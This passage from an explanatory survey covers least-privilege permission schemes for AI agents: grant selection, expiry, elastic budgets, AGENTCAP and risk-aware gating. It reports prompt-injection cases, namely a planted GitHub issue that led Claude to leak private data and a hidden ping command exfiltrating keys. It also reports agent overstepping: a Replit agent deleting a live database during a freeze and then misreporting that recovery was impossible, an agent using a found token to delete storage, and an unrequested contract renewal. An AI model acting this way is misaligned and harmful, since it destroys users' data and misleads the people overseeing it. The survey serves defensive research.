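Existing risk ratings are often too coarse to help choose between competing minimal grants. Microsoft rates almost every Graph permission from 1 to 4, but the competing grants had equal ratings in 67.4% of pairs for programs acting for a work user and 74.4% for programs acting on their own. For one task, listing and creating permission grants, a program could use either of two permissions that Microsoft rates 4, even though one gives access to 11 operations and the other to 355.

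### How models choose between sufficient grants

Xu also tested six leading models, each from a different company. For 285 Graph tasks, the models saw both minimal and larger grants and had to choose the one that gave the least additional authority. They chose a minimal grant in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions.

But in 22.1% of decisions, another option was at least as good on all four of Xu's measures and better on at least one. The measures are how many operations the grant includes, how many of those change something, how many services it reaches, and whether it includes administrative functions.

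These two results are compatible because a minimal grant can still be large. To edit a message in a Teams channel, an agent could hold a minimal grant that allows 6 operations or another that allows 265. The larger grant counts as minimal because the smaller one allows at least one operation that the larger one doesn't, but few people would choose it for that reason.

Part of the problem was that the models saw only the permissions' names. In a separate test where every option was minimal, they chose the one with the fewest operations 54.6% of the time. When Xu also showed them how many operations each grant allowed, this rose to 79.9%. Three of the models then chose the narrowest grant almost every time, while the other three did so in 53% to 77% of decisions. Showing the numbers is an easy improvement, but a rule for breaking ties is still needed.

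Xu's percentages describe published tables, not the work of deployed agents. The problem could be more or less common in practice than 3.2% suggests, depending on how often real requests involve the few tasks with several minimal grants. The models also chose from a prepared list, whereas a deployed agent has to compose its own request and might ask for too little or name a scope that doesn't exist.

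The companies that define the scopes could remove many of these choices. If two grants both cover a task, the task lies in their overlap, so a new scope covering only the overlap would be smaller than either. Xu thinks an intermediate scope within an existing area would be enough for 41% to 67% of the competing pairs. The BigQuery pair is harder because it needs a scope that is both narrow and limited in what it can change, which few services offer.

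### Permissions that outlast their use

An agent that requests permissions one step at a time needn't end up with more than a single well-chosen grant would have given it. Xu tested this with 23,448 invented Google tasks of two to eight methods. Software that picked the narrowest grant at each step accumulated the smallest grant for the whole task at least 98.8% of the time. However, requesting permissions step by step doesn't determine how long the agent keeps each one.

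*CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures excess permission by counting one unit of exposure for each permission available during a step that doesn't need it. Suppose an agent has to read a file, change a setting and send a message, and each step needs a different permission. If the agent holds all three permissions throughout, two are unnecessary at every step, for a total of 6. If it receives each permission when first needed and then keeps it, the total is 0 + 1 + 2, or 3. If it holds each permission only during the step that needs it, the total is 0.

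Each unneeded permission an agent holds during a step counts as one unit of excess. If a task has n steps and each needs a different permission, holding all the permissions throughout gives n(n − 1) units. Adding each permission when it is needed and keeping it until the end gives half that. For seven steps, the totals are 42 and 21. Asking the user at each step, as in the Model Context Protocol's procedure, removes only the half that comes from granting permissions too early. The other half comes from keeping them after they are needed.

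Yu and colleagues confirmed this pattern on 12 invented workflows of four to seven steps, covering file storage, communication and cloud services.

| When the agent holds permissions | Average exposure | Part left over after last use |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in the area, throughout | 117.33 | 13 |
| Everything the task needs, throughout | 26 | 13 |
| Each permission from its first use onwards | 13 | 13 |
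| Each permission for one step | 0 | 0 |

Predicting the task perfectly cut exposure from 117.33 to 26, by far the largest reduction, but only expiry removed the 13 units in the last column.

In a small live test, an agent running Qwen2 7B read a message, drafted and sent a reply, and archived the original. After the reply went out, the agent received a fake delivery receipt containing an instruction to send a second message to a stranger. It tried to send that message in every run. The message went out in all nine runs where the agent still had permission to send, and in none of the three where that permission had expired. The agent completed its real task in every run.

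This shows that expiry can work, but the researchers tested it under easy conditions. Their software had exact information about what each step needed. None of the 12 workflows used a permission twice, retried a failed step or changed plan partway through. If the first reply had bounced, the agent would have needed to send another, and expiry would have blocked it. Deciding that a permission won't be needed again is also a prediction, and it can be wrong in the same two ways.

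### Elastic least privilege

Parkinson and colleagues propose elastic least privilege, a system that doesn't need an exact forecast. An agent always holds a small set of permissions, called its baseline. Its owner also sets an envelope, the most the agent may hold without a change of policy. Within the envelope, the agent can take on extra permissions as leases, which expire automatically. A ceiling forbids certain operations and combinations outright. Holding extra permissions uses up the budget described earlier, which refills over time.

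More powerful permissions have shorter leases. In the paper's example, the longest lease is 60 minutes divided by the permission's weight, so an agent could have read access for an hour, write access for 20 minutes and administrator access for less than seven minutes. The agent can return a permission early to stop being charged for it.

The cost per minute of the extra permissions is:

s × Σ(h × w)

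Here w is the weight of each permission, h is an amount added for repeated requests, and s is the multiplier described earlier. The forbidden combination, from a guideline called the Agents Rule of Two, is untrusted text, sensitive data and a way to change or send things outside the session.

Parkinson and colleagues illustrate the formula with a coding agent, but it applies equally to the traveller. Suppose a storm cancels her flight to Denver and the airline offers a free change. Her agent's baseline lets it search public travel pages, which may contain text from strangers, so the session starts with one of the three forbidden elements, and s is 1.5.

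The agent asks to read her booking, which she hasn't classed as sensitive. Ten minutes later, it has found a suitable flight and asks for permission to change the booking. That adds a second element, so s doubles to 3. In Parkinson and colleagues' illustration, each earlier request adds 0.25 to h, and that amount halves every 30 minutes, so h for the new permission is 1 + 0.25 × 2^(−10/30), or about 1.2. The change takes five minutes, and the agent then returns both permissions.

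| Minutes | Extra permissions | s | Σ(h × w) | Cost per minute | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | Read the booking | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 15 |
| 10 to 15 | Read and change the booking | 3 | 1 + (1.2 × 3) = 4.6 | 13.8 | 69 |

The total is 84 units. If the agent had requested both permissions at the start and held them for all 15 minutes, it would have used 12 units a minute, or 180 in total. So an agent trying to conserve its budget would wait to request the second permission until it was ready to make the change.

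The traveller's agent stays well within the illustrative budget of 600 units, which refills at 5 a minute. The budget stays full for the first ten minutes and then falls by 44.

Now suppose the airline emails a code to confirm the change. Her inbox is sensitive data, the third element, so the system refuses access even though the agent has 556 units left. Giving up its permission to change the booking wouldn't help, because the element it added would still count. The traveller has to type in the code or approve an exception. Parkinson and colleagues accept that the ceiling will sometimes block legitimate work like this.

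The system needs an owner who can set a sensible envelope of permissions, and someone to label which tools involve sensitive data or untrusted text. Both jobs require rougher predictions than listing every permission a task will need, and people can do them once for many tasks. For example, nobody has to predict that a storm will cancel the flight and the agent will have to change the booking. But if a label is wrong, the ceiling can miss a dangerous combination of tools.

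The budget also limits access over time, but this doesn't necessarily limit damage, because an agent can leak a document within seconds of opening it. Parkinson and colleagues therefore recommend putting irreversible operations under the ceiling or requiring approval for each use.

Parkinson and colleagues propose elastic least privilege but report no experiment on it, only a short simulation with values they chose to make the model's behaviour visible. The biggest unknown is whether agents would respond to the prices. In the rerun of ToolPrivBench, labelling tools with their privilege level mainly delayed escalation unless the agent was also told to use less privilege. Parkinson and colleagues suggest comparing agents that see no prices, agents told to use the least privilege, agents that see prices without a budget, and agents with an enforced budget. If only the enforced budget changed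 agents' behaviour, showing them the prices would add little.

### Records from real deployments

Researchers have mostly studied this question with tasks they wrote themselves, which makes the right answer easier to know. Xu points out that FORTIS and ToolPrivBench were both designed to have a clear smallest choice, and that ToolPrivBench's reviewers removed ambiguous cases. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* assigns each task a sufficient level of authority, which was possible because the tasks were written for the study. A company whose employees can type any request doesn't have a predetermined right answer for each one.

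According to Xu, no public record shows which operations deployed agents perform and how often. Parkinson and colleagues call for a shared collection of agent runs, labelled with the privileges involved. For each task, it would help to have the user's original request, the permissions available at each step, the operations the agent used, any refusals and whether the task succeeded. An agent's use of a permission doesn't prove that the task required it, as PRISM's unnecessary terminal showed, so researchers would also have to repeat a sample of tasks with permissions removed, both singly and in combination.

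They could then ask a person or a model to predict the permissions from the original request alone, and compare the prediction with what the task turned out to need. The reasons for the misses would matter more than their number. If most were permissions the task was always going to need, such as access to the photo program's temporary folder, better prediction could fix them, which would favour setting permissions in advance. If most arose from something the agent discovered along the way, such as a cancelled flight, even a perfect reading of the request would miss them, and agents would need a way to get more access during the work.

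The same records would show how often real tasks have several minimal grants, and how often an agent needs a permission again after seeming to have finished with it. A company can start collecting these records by running a predictor in record-only mode. Publishing them is harder, because they would contain users' requests and a fairly complete list of what the company's agents can access.

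## How much harm do smaller permissions prevent?

Limiting an agent's permissions to what its task needs prevents harm only if the agent would have misused one of the permissions removed. How likely that is depends on why the agent goes wrong. It may make an honest mistake, an attacker may hijack it, or it may overstep on its own by using access that nobody meant it to use for the task.

### Mistakes, hijacking and overstepping

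For each operation o in the excess, let p(o) be the probability that the agent misuses it during the task, and h(o) the cost if it does. Cutting the grant down to T then prevents an expected loss of:

Σ p(o) × h(o), for every o in A(F) \ T

This is the general form of the earlier calculation for the Denver booking. The three causes of harm give very different values of p.

An agent that makes an honest mistake is still trying to do its task, so most of its errors involve operations the task needs. A booking agent is much more likely to choose the wrong date than to delete the traveller's email. Tight limits on the agent's permissions reduce the harm from such errors but leave most of them possible.

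An attacker looks for the operations that would do the most harm. A permission that an agent would almost never misuse by accident may be the first one that a hijacked agent uses, so granting fewer permissions should help most against attacks.

An agent oversteps if, for example, a service refuses its login and it searches for someone else's. Smaller permissions help if the agent can't get the missing access elsewhere. But the agent may keep looking, so the limit has to cover everything it can actually do, including with any credentials left on the same computer.

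### A planted instruction on GitHub

The GitHub attack mentioned earlier was a demonstration by the security company Invariant Labs, described in *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025). Its researchers set up an account with several private repositories and a public one for a Pac-Man game. In the public repository, they posted an issue (a bug report that anyone on GitHub can write) containing instructions for an agent. They then asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues. It read the private repositories and copied what it found into a proposed code change in the public one, where anyone could read the account owner's salary and plans to move to South America.

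The task needed only two read-only tools in one repository. The broad token in Parkinson and colleagues' example gives about 40 tools access to all of the user's repositories, and 16 of those tools can make changes. A token that could read only the Pac-Man repository would have stopped the attack, because the agent would have had nothing private to leak. A token that could read every repository but write to none would have blocked the proposed code change, but the agent might still have leaked the data through another tool, such as a web browser.

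A shorter token lifetime would not have helped, because the attack happened during the task. Approval requests might have helped. The program the researchers used asks the user before each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs says many users choose "Always Allow".

Fixing a failing build would require permission to change the game's code. Even with that permission, a hijacked agent limited to the game's repository could damage only the game. Invariant Labs, which sells software for enforcing such limits, recommends allowing agents only one repository per session. That rule permits both tasks, but it blocks legitimate work that spans two repositories.

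GitHub (2025) later added a check for secrets, such as access tokens, in agents' tool calls involving public repositories. It would probably have missed the data in this demonstration, because a salary doesn't look like a credential.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 an agent deleted a live database without any known attack. Fortune (2025) reports that Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an app with an agent from Replit, a software development platform. The agent wiped records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies during a freeze, when it was supposed to change nothing. According to SaaStr, the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters. It then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he was able to restore it.

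It is hard to say whether this was a mistake or overstepping. The agent later wrote that it had panicked when a query returned no results. But a model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, and this agent had just been wrong about the recovery.

Either way, limiting the agent to a separate development database would have prevented the deletion. SaaStr says it hadn't realised that the app used a single database for both development and live data. Read-only access would also have saved the records, but it would have stopped the agent from adding test data. Permission to edit records but not delete them would have given less protection, because an agent can destroy a record by overwriting it. The freeze was only an instruction, so it didn't limit what the agent was able to do.

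Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said such a deletion "should never be possible" and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. Replit's documentation now says that the agent's sessions connect to the development database, while the published app uses the live one. The agent may still be able to affect live data indirectly. If it writes code that deletes records and the user publishes that code, the app will run it on the live database.

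In April 2026 another agent took nine seconds to delete live data at PocketOS, whose software is used mainly by car rental companies. According to Railway, which hosted the data, the agent was working on an unrelated problem when it found a Railway access token on the user's computer and used it to delete a storage volume (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). PocketOS's founder says he had created the token only to manage web addresses and didn't know it could delete anything (heise online, *AI agent deletes data*).

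The token gave access to the whole account, although Railway also offered tokens for a single project or for one environment within it, such as a test version. A token for the test environment would have prevented the deletion, but one for the live environment probably wouldn't have, because these scopes limit which systems a token gives access to, not which actions it allows there. Removing tools from the agent's list would have made no difference if the agent could still run commands and read the token.

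Railway recovered the data. It now waits 48 hours before carrying out deletions requested by programs, as it already did for deletions made through its website. In the formula above, the delay reduces h(o), the harm from a wrongful deletion, while a narrower token reduces p(o).

### AGENTCAP: permission for one call at a time

An incident can suggest which limit would have prevented the harm, but not how many ordinary tasks that limit would have blocked. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026), published in November, measured both. In the paper's system, software outside the model checks each proposed tool call and issues a short-lived token for each one that passes. A second program verifies the token before the tool runs.

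In the banking example, permission to send money lasts 30 seconds and covers one payment. The agent must first get permission to check the balance. The payee must also appear in a trusted source, such as the user's request, so the software refuses a payee named only in a transaction record. By default, the agent loses permission to make changes after two refusals and all its permissions after three, which limits an agent that keeps looking for a way round the rules.

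The researchers tested AGENTCAP on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, another collection of simulated attacks, using two older OpenAI models.

| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks, normal access | Successful attacks, AGENTCAP | Tasks completed under attack, normal access | Tasks completed under attack, AGENTCAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 73.6% | 74.9% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 75.7% | 75.0% |
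| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 74.1% | 69.9% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 73.0% | 69.9% |

The drawback is clearer when nobody is attacking. Of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, agents completed three fewer with GPT-4o (a drop of 3.1 percentage points) and seven fewer with GPT-5.4 (7.2 points).

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. Suppose one task in 1,000 contains an attack. Over 100,000 tasks, the GPT-5.4 results imply that AGENTCAP would stop about 33 attacks and make about 7,200 more tasks fail, or more than 200 extra failures for each attack stopped. A bank might accept that, but someone using an agent to compare restaurants probably wouldn't. The estimate is rough because it is based on seven tasks in a single run, and in practice a user could approve some of the blocked calls.

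Part of the improvement comes from checking the source of a payee's name rather than from granting fewer permissions. In a separate scenario, AGENTCAP blocked all three malicious calls. A simpler system that limited only how long permissions lasted and how often the agent could use them let eight calls through before the allowance ran out. Short-lived permissions therefore offer little protection by themselves against an attacker who acts quickly.

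Three kinds of attack still worked against GPT-4o. Some were meant only to change the agent's written answer, which no limit on tools can prevent. Others changed a value that the policy didn't protect, and the rest inserted a false value through a field that the policy hadn't marked as untrusted.

These results probably overstate how well the system would work in practice. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote the policies by hand after reading descriptions of the benchmarks' tools and tasks, although they didn't change them once testing began. A company seldom knows its agents' tasks that well. The attacks were also fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker who learned the policy could target the values it left unprotected. Progent, which writes its rules automatically, stopped about as many attacks in the same GPT-4o test but completed only 59.6% of tasks under attack, fewer than its developers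 had reported.

### Risk-aware causal gating: hiding tools until they are needed

*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Suresh Babu, June 2026) tests risk-aware causal gating, a method that changes the agent's tools at every step. Each tool has a description of what it needs, what it produces and how risky it is. Software works out a sequence of tools that leads to the goal and gives the agent only the next one. If that tool is risky, the agent can't see it until a trusted step has recorded the necessary approval.

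For example, a user asks the agent to reply to Dana's email about a budget. The agent has to find the email, read it, draft a reply and send it. The agent gets the sending tool only after a trusted step has confirmed the recipient. If the user asks only for a summary, the agent never gets the sending tool.

The researchers built a benchmark with 100 tools and 182 tasks, and made 240 attacks on 80 of those tasks. They first replaced the language model with a simple program that obeyed every planted instruction if it had the tool the attacker wanted.

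| How the software chose the tools | Average risky tools available per step | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| All tools | 26 | 100% |
| The ten best keyword matches | 2.66 | 100% |
| Every tool that could run at that point | 1.51 | 75% |
| The next tool needed, ignoring risk | 0.20 | 25% |
| Risk-aware causal gating | 0.18 | 0% |

The program completed every task under all five methods. Keyword matching removed about 90% of the risky tools but stopped no attacks, because the tool the attacker wanted was still available each time. So the number of permissions removed is a poor measure of the harm prevented.

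Iyer and Suresh Babu then ran the last two methods with seven language models, including Claude Opus 4. Without the risk check, 25% of attacks on each model led to a high-risk call, and with it none did. The models completed every task that needed an approved risky action.

The zeros are almost guaranteed, since an agent can't call a tool it doesn't have. The more useful finding is that the agent could still finish its work. However, the researchers wrote the tasks, so the software always had information about which tools led to the goal. A request to sort out a cancelled trip doesn't include that information. The 25% arises because 20 of the 80 attacked tasks contained a risky shortcut, so it isn't an estimate of real risk.

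The protection also depends on keeping attackers away from the record of approvals. In a test where attackers could use planted text to forge an approval, their success rate returned to 25%. The method also doesn't check what the agent sends once it legitimately has the sending tool.

### Harm within the grant

As with the Denver ticket for the wrong day, an agent can do harm using only the permissions its task needs.

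OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an agent that processes invoices, finds that a subscription to document-signing software is about to lapse, and pays to renew it. The company allows payments to this supplier, and the amount is within the limit, but nobody asked the agent to commit the company to a new contract. A lower payment cap wouldn't necessarily have stopped the renewal. Limiting the agent to paying approved invoices would have, as would sending new commitments to a person for approval.

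The guide recommends identifying the most serious action an agent can complete before an independent person or system has to make another decision. For the traveller, that might be buying a non-refundable ticket for up to $600. If she has to confirm the date and fare first, the agent can't complete a purchase on its own, although she might still overlook a wrong date. A refundable ticket would reduce the cost of the mistake without changing the agent's permissions.

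### Permissions that are dangerous together

A combination of permissions can be more dangerous than the sum of their separate risks. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an attack on Claude Code using ping, a command that checks whether another computer is reachable. Claude Code required approval for many commands that could send data to unknown sites, but not for ping. The attacker hid an instruction in a code file telling the agent to read secret keys and then ping an address that contained them. Looking up the address sent the keys to the attacker's server.

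In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) explains that an attacker can steal data from an agent that combines three abilities: reading private information, reading text that an attacker may have written, and communicating with the outside world. In the GitHub demonstration, a single set of tools supplied all three. Willison, a software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", doubts that products claiming to catch 95% of attacks are good enough, and advises users to avoid combining the three abilities.

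Least privilege alone doesn't rule out theft, because some tasks need all three permissions. To answer the traveller's emails from hotels, for example, an agent has to read messages from strangers, look at her bookings and send replies.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule that an agent should have no more than two of the three abilities in one session. Meta defines two of the abilities more broadly, grouping access to sensitive systems with access to private data, and the power to change something with outside communication. Parkinson and colleagues used the rule as the ceiling in their budget system.

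An agent that needs all three shouldn't work without supervision, such as a person approving its actions. Meta's example is a travel assistant that searches the web and has access to the user's private details. The user must confirm every reservation or payment, and the assistant can't open web addresses it has made up, because an address can carry stolen data.

In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison objects to treating an agent as safe when it processes untrustworthy input and can change things, even if it has no access to private data. An attacker who hijacked such an agent could still, for instance, use it to insert malicious code into a public project.

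The rule also wouldn't have prevented the Replit deletion. That agent could read and change live data, but there is no sign that it had read an attacker's text, so it had only two of the three properties. Meta says the rule doesn't protect against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and that it supplements least privilege.

### Tracking where information goes

The Rule of Two can also block harmless work, because it applies to a whole session even if no private data would leave it. Information-flow tracking instead labels each piece of data to show whether its source is trusted and who may see it. When the agent combines several pieces, the result takes the strictest of their labels, and each tool checks the labels before it acts.

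In the GitHub demonstration, the salary would carry a "private" label. The software would block the agent from putting it in a public code change, even though the agent had permission to read the private repository and write to the public one. The agent could still use both repositories for work that didn't reveal anything private.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues proposed in March 2025, was an early system of this kind for agents. The agent first turns the user's request into a program, and other software can then analyse how data would move through it. A later system, FIDES, labels data while the agent works and checks the labels at every step. AGENTCAP's check on payees draws on the same idea, and PAuth's signed envelopes also tie a value to its source.

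Christodorescu and colleagues examined 11 real attacks on agents and judged which security principles each had broken. In their case descriptions, they identify a failure of least privilege in six attacks and a failure to control information flow in all 11. They chose the cases to illustrate a range of attacks, so the proportions may not hold for attacks in general.

Some of the classifications are also debatable. In one case, a user asked OpenAI's Operator agent to look into a GitHub issue, and a planted instruction sent it to another website where she was already logged in. The agent copied her personal details from that site into the attacker's page. The paper doesn't count this as a failure of least privilege, but the agent didn't need access to her other accounts to look into the issue.

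The main practical difficulty is that restrictive labels spread. If a model reads a private email and a stranger's web page together, anything it writes afterwards could depend on both. Cautious software would label all of it private and untrusted, and block much of what the user wants done. Christodorescu and colleagues consider information-flow control for language models an unsolved problem. People also have to label the sources correctly, and unlabeled fields were one reason some attacks got past AGENTCAP.

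### Limits that the resource doesn't enforce

A limit in the agent's software applies only to actions taken through that software. Suppose the traveller's payment tool blocks anything over $600, but her agent also has a browser logged in to an airline account with a saved card. The agent could buy a $900 ticket there, because the airline doesn't know about her limit. OpenAI advises companies to check authorisation separately at the system an action would affect. For this booking, the limit would have to be on the card, so that the issuer refuses the payment whichever tool the agent uses.
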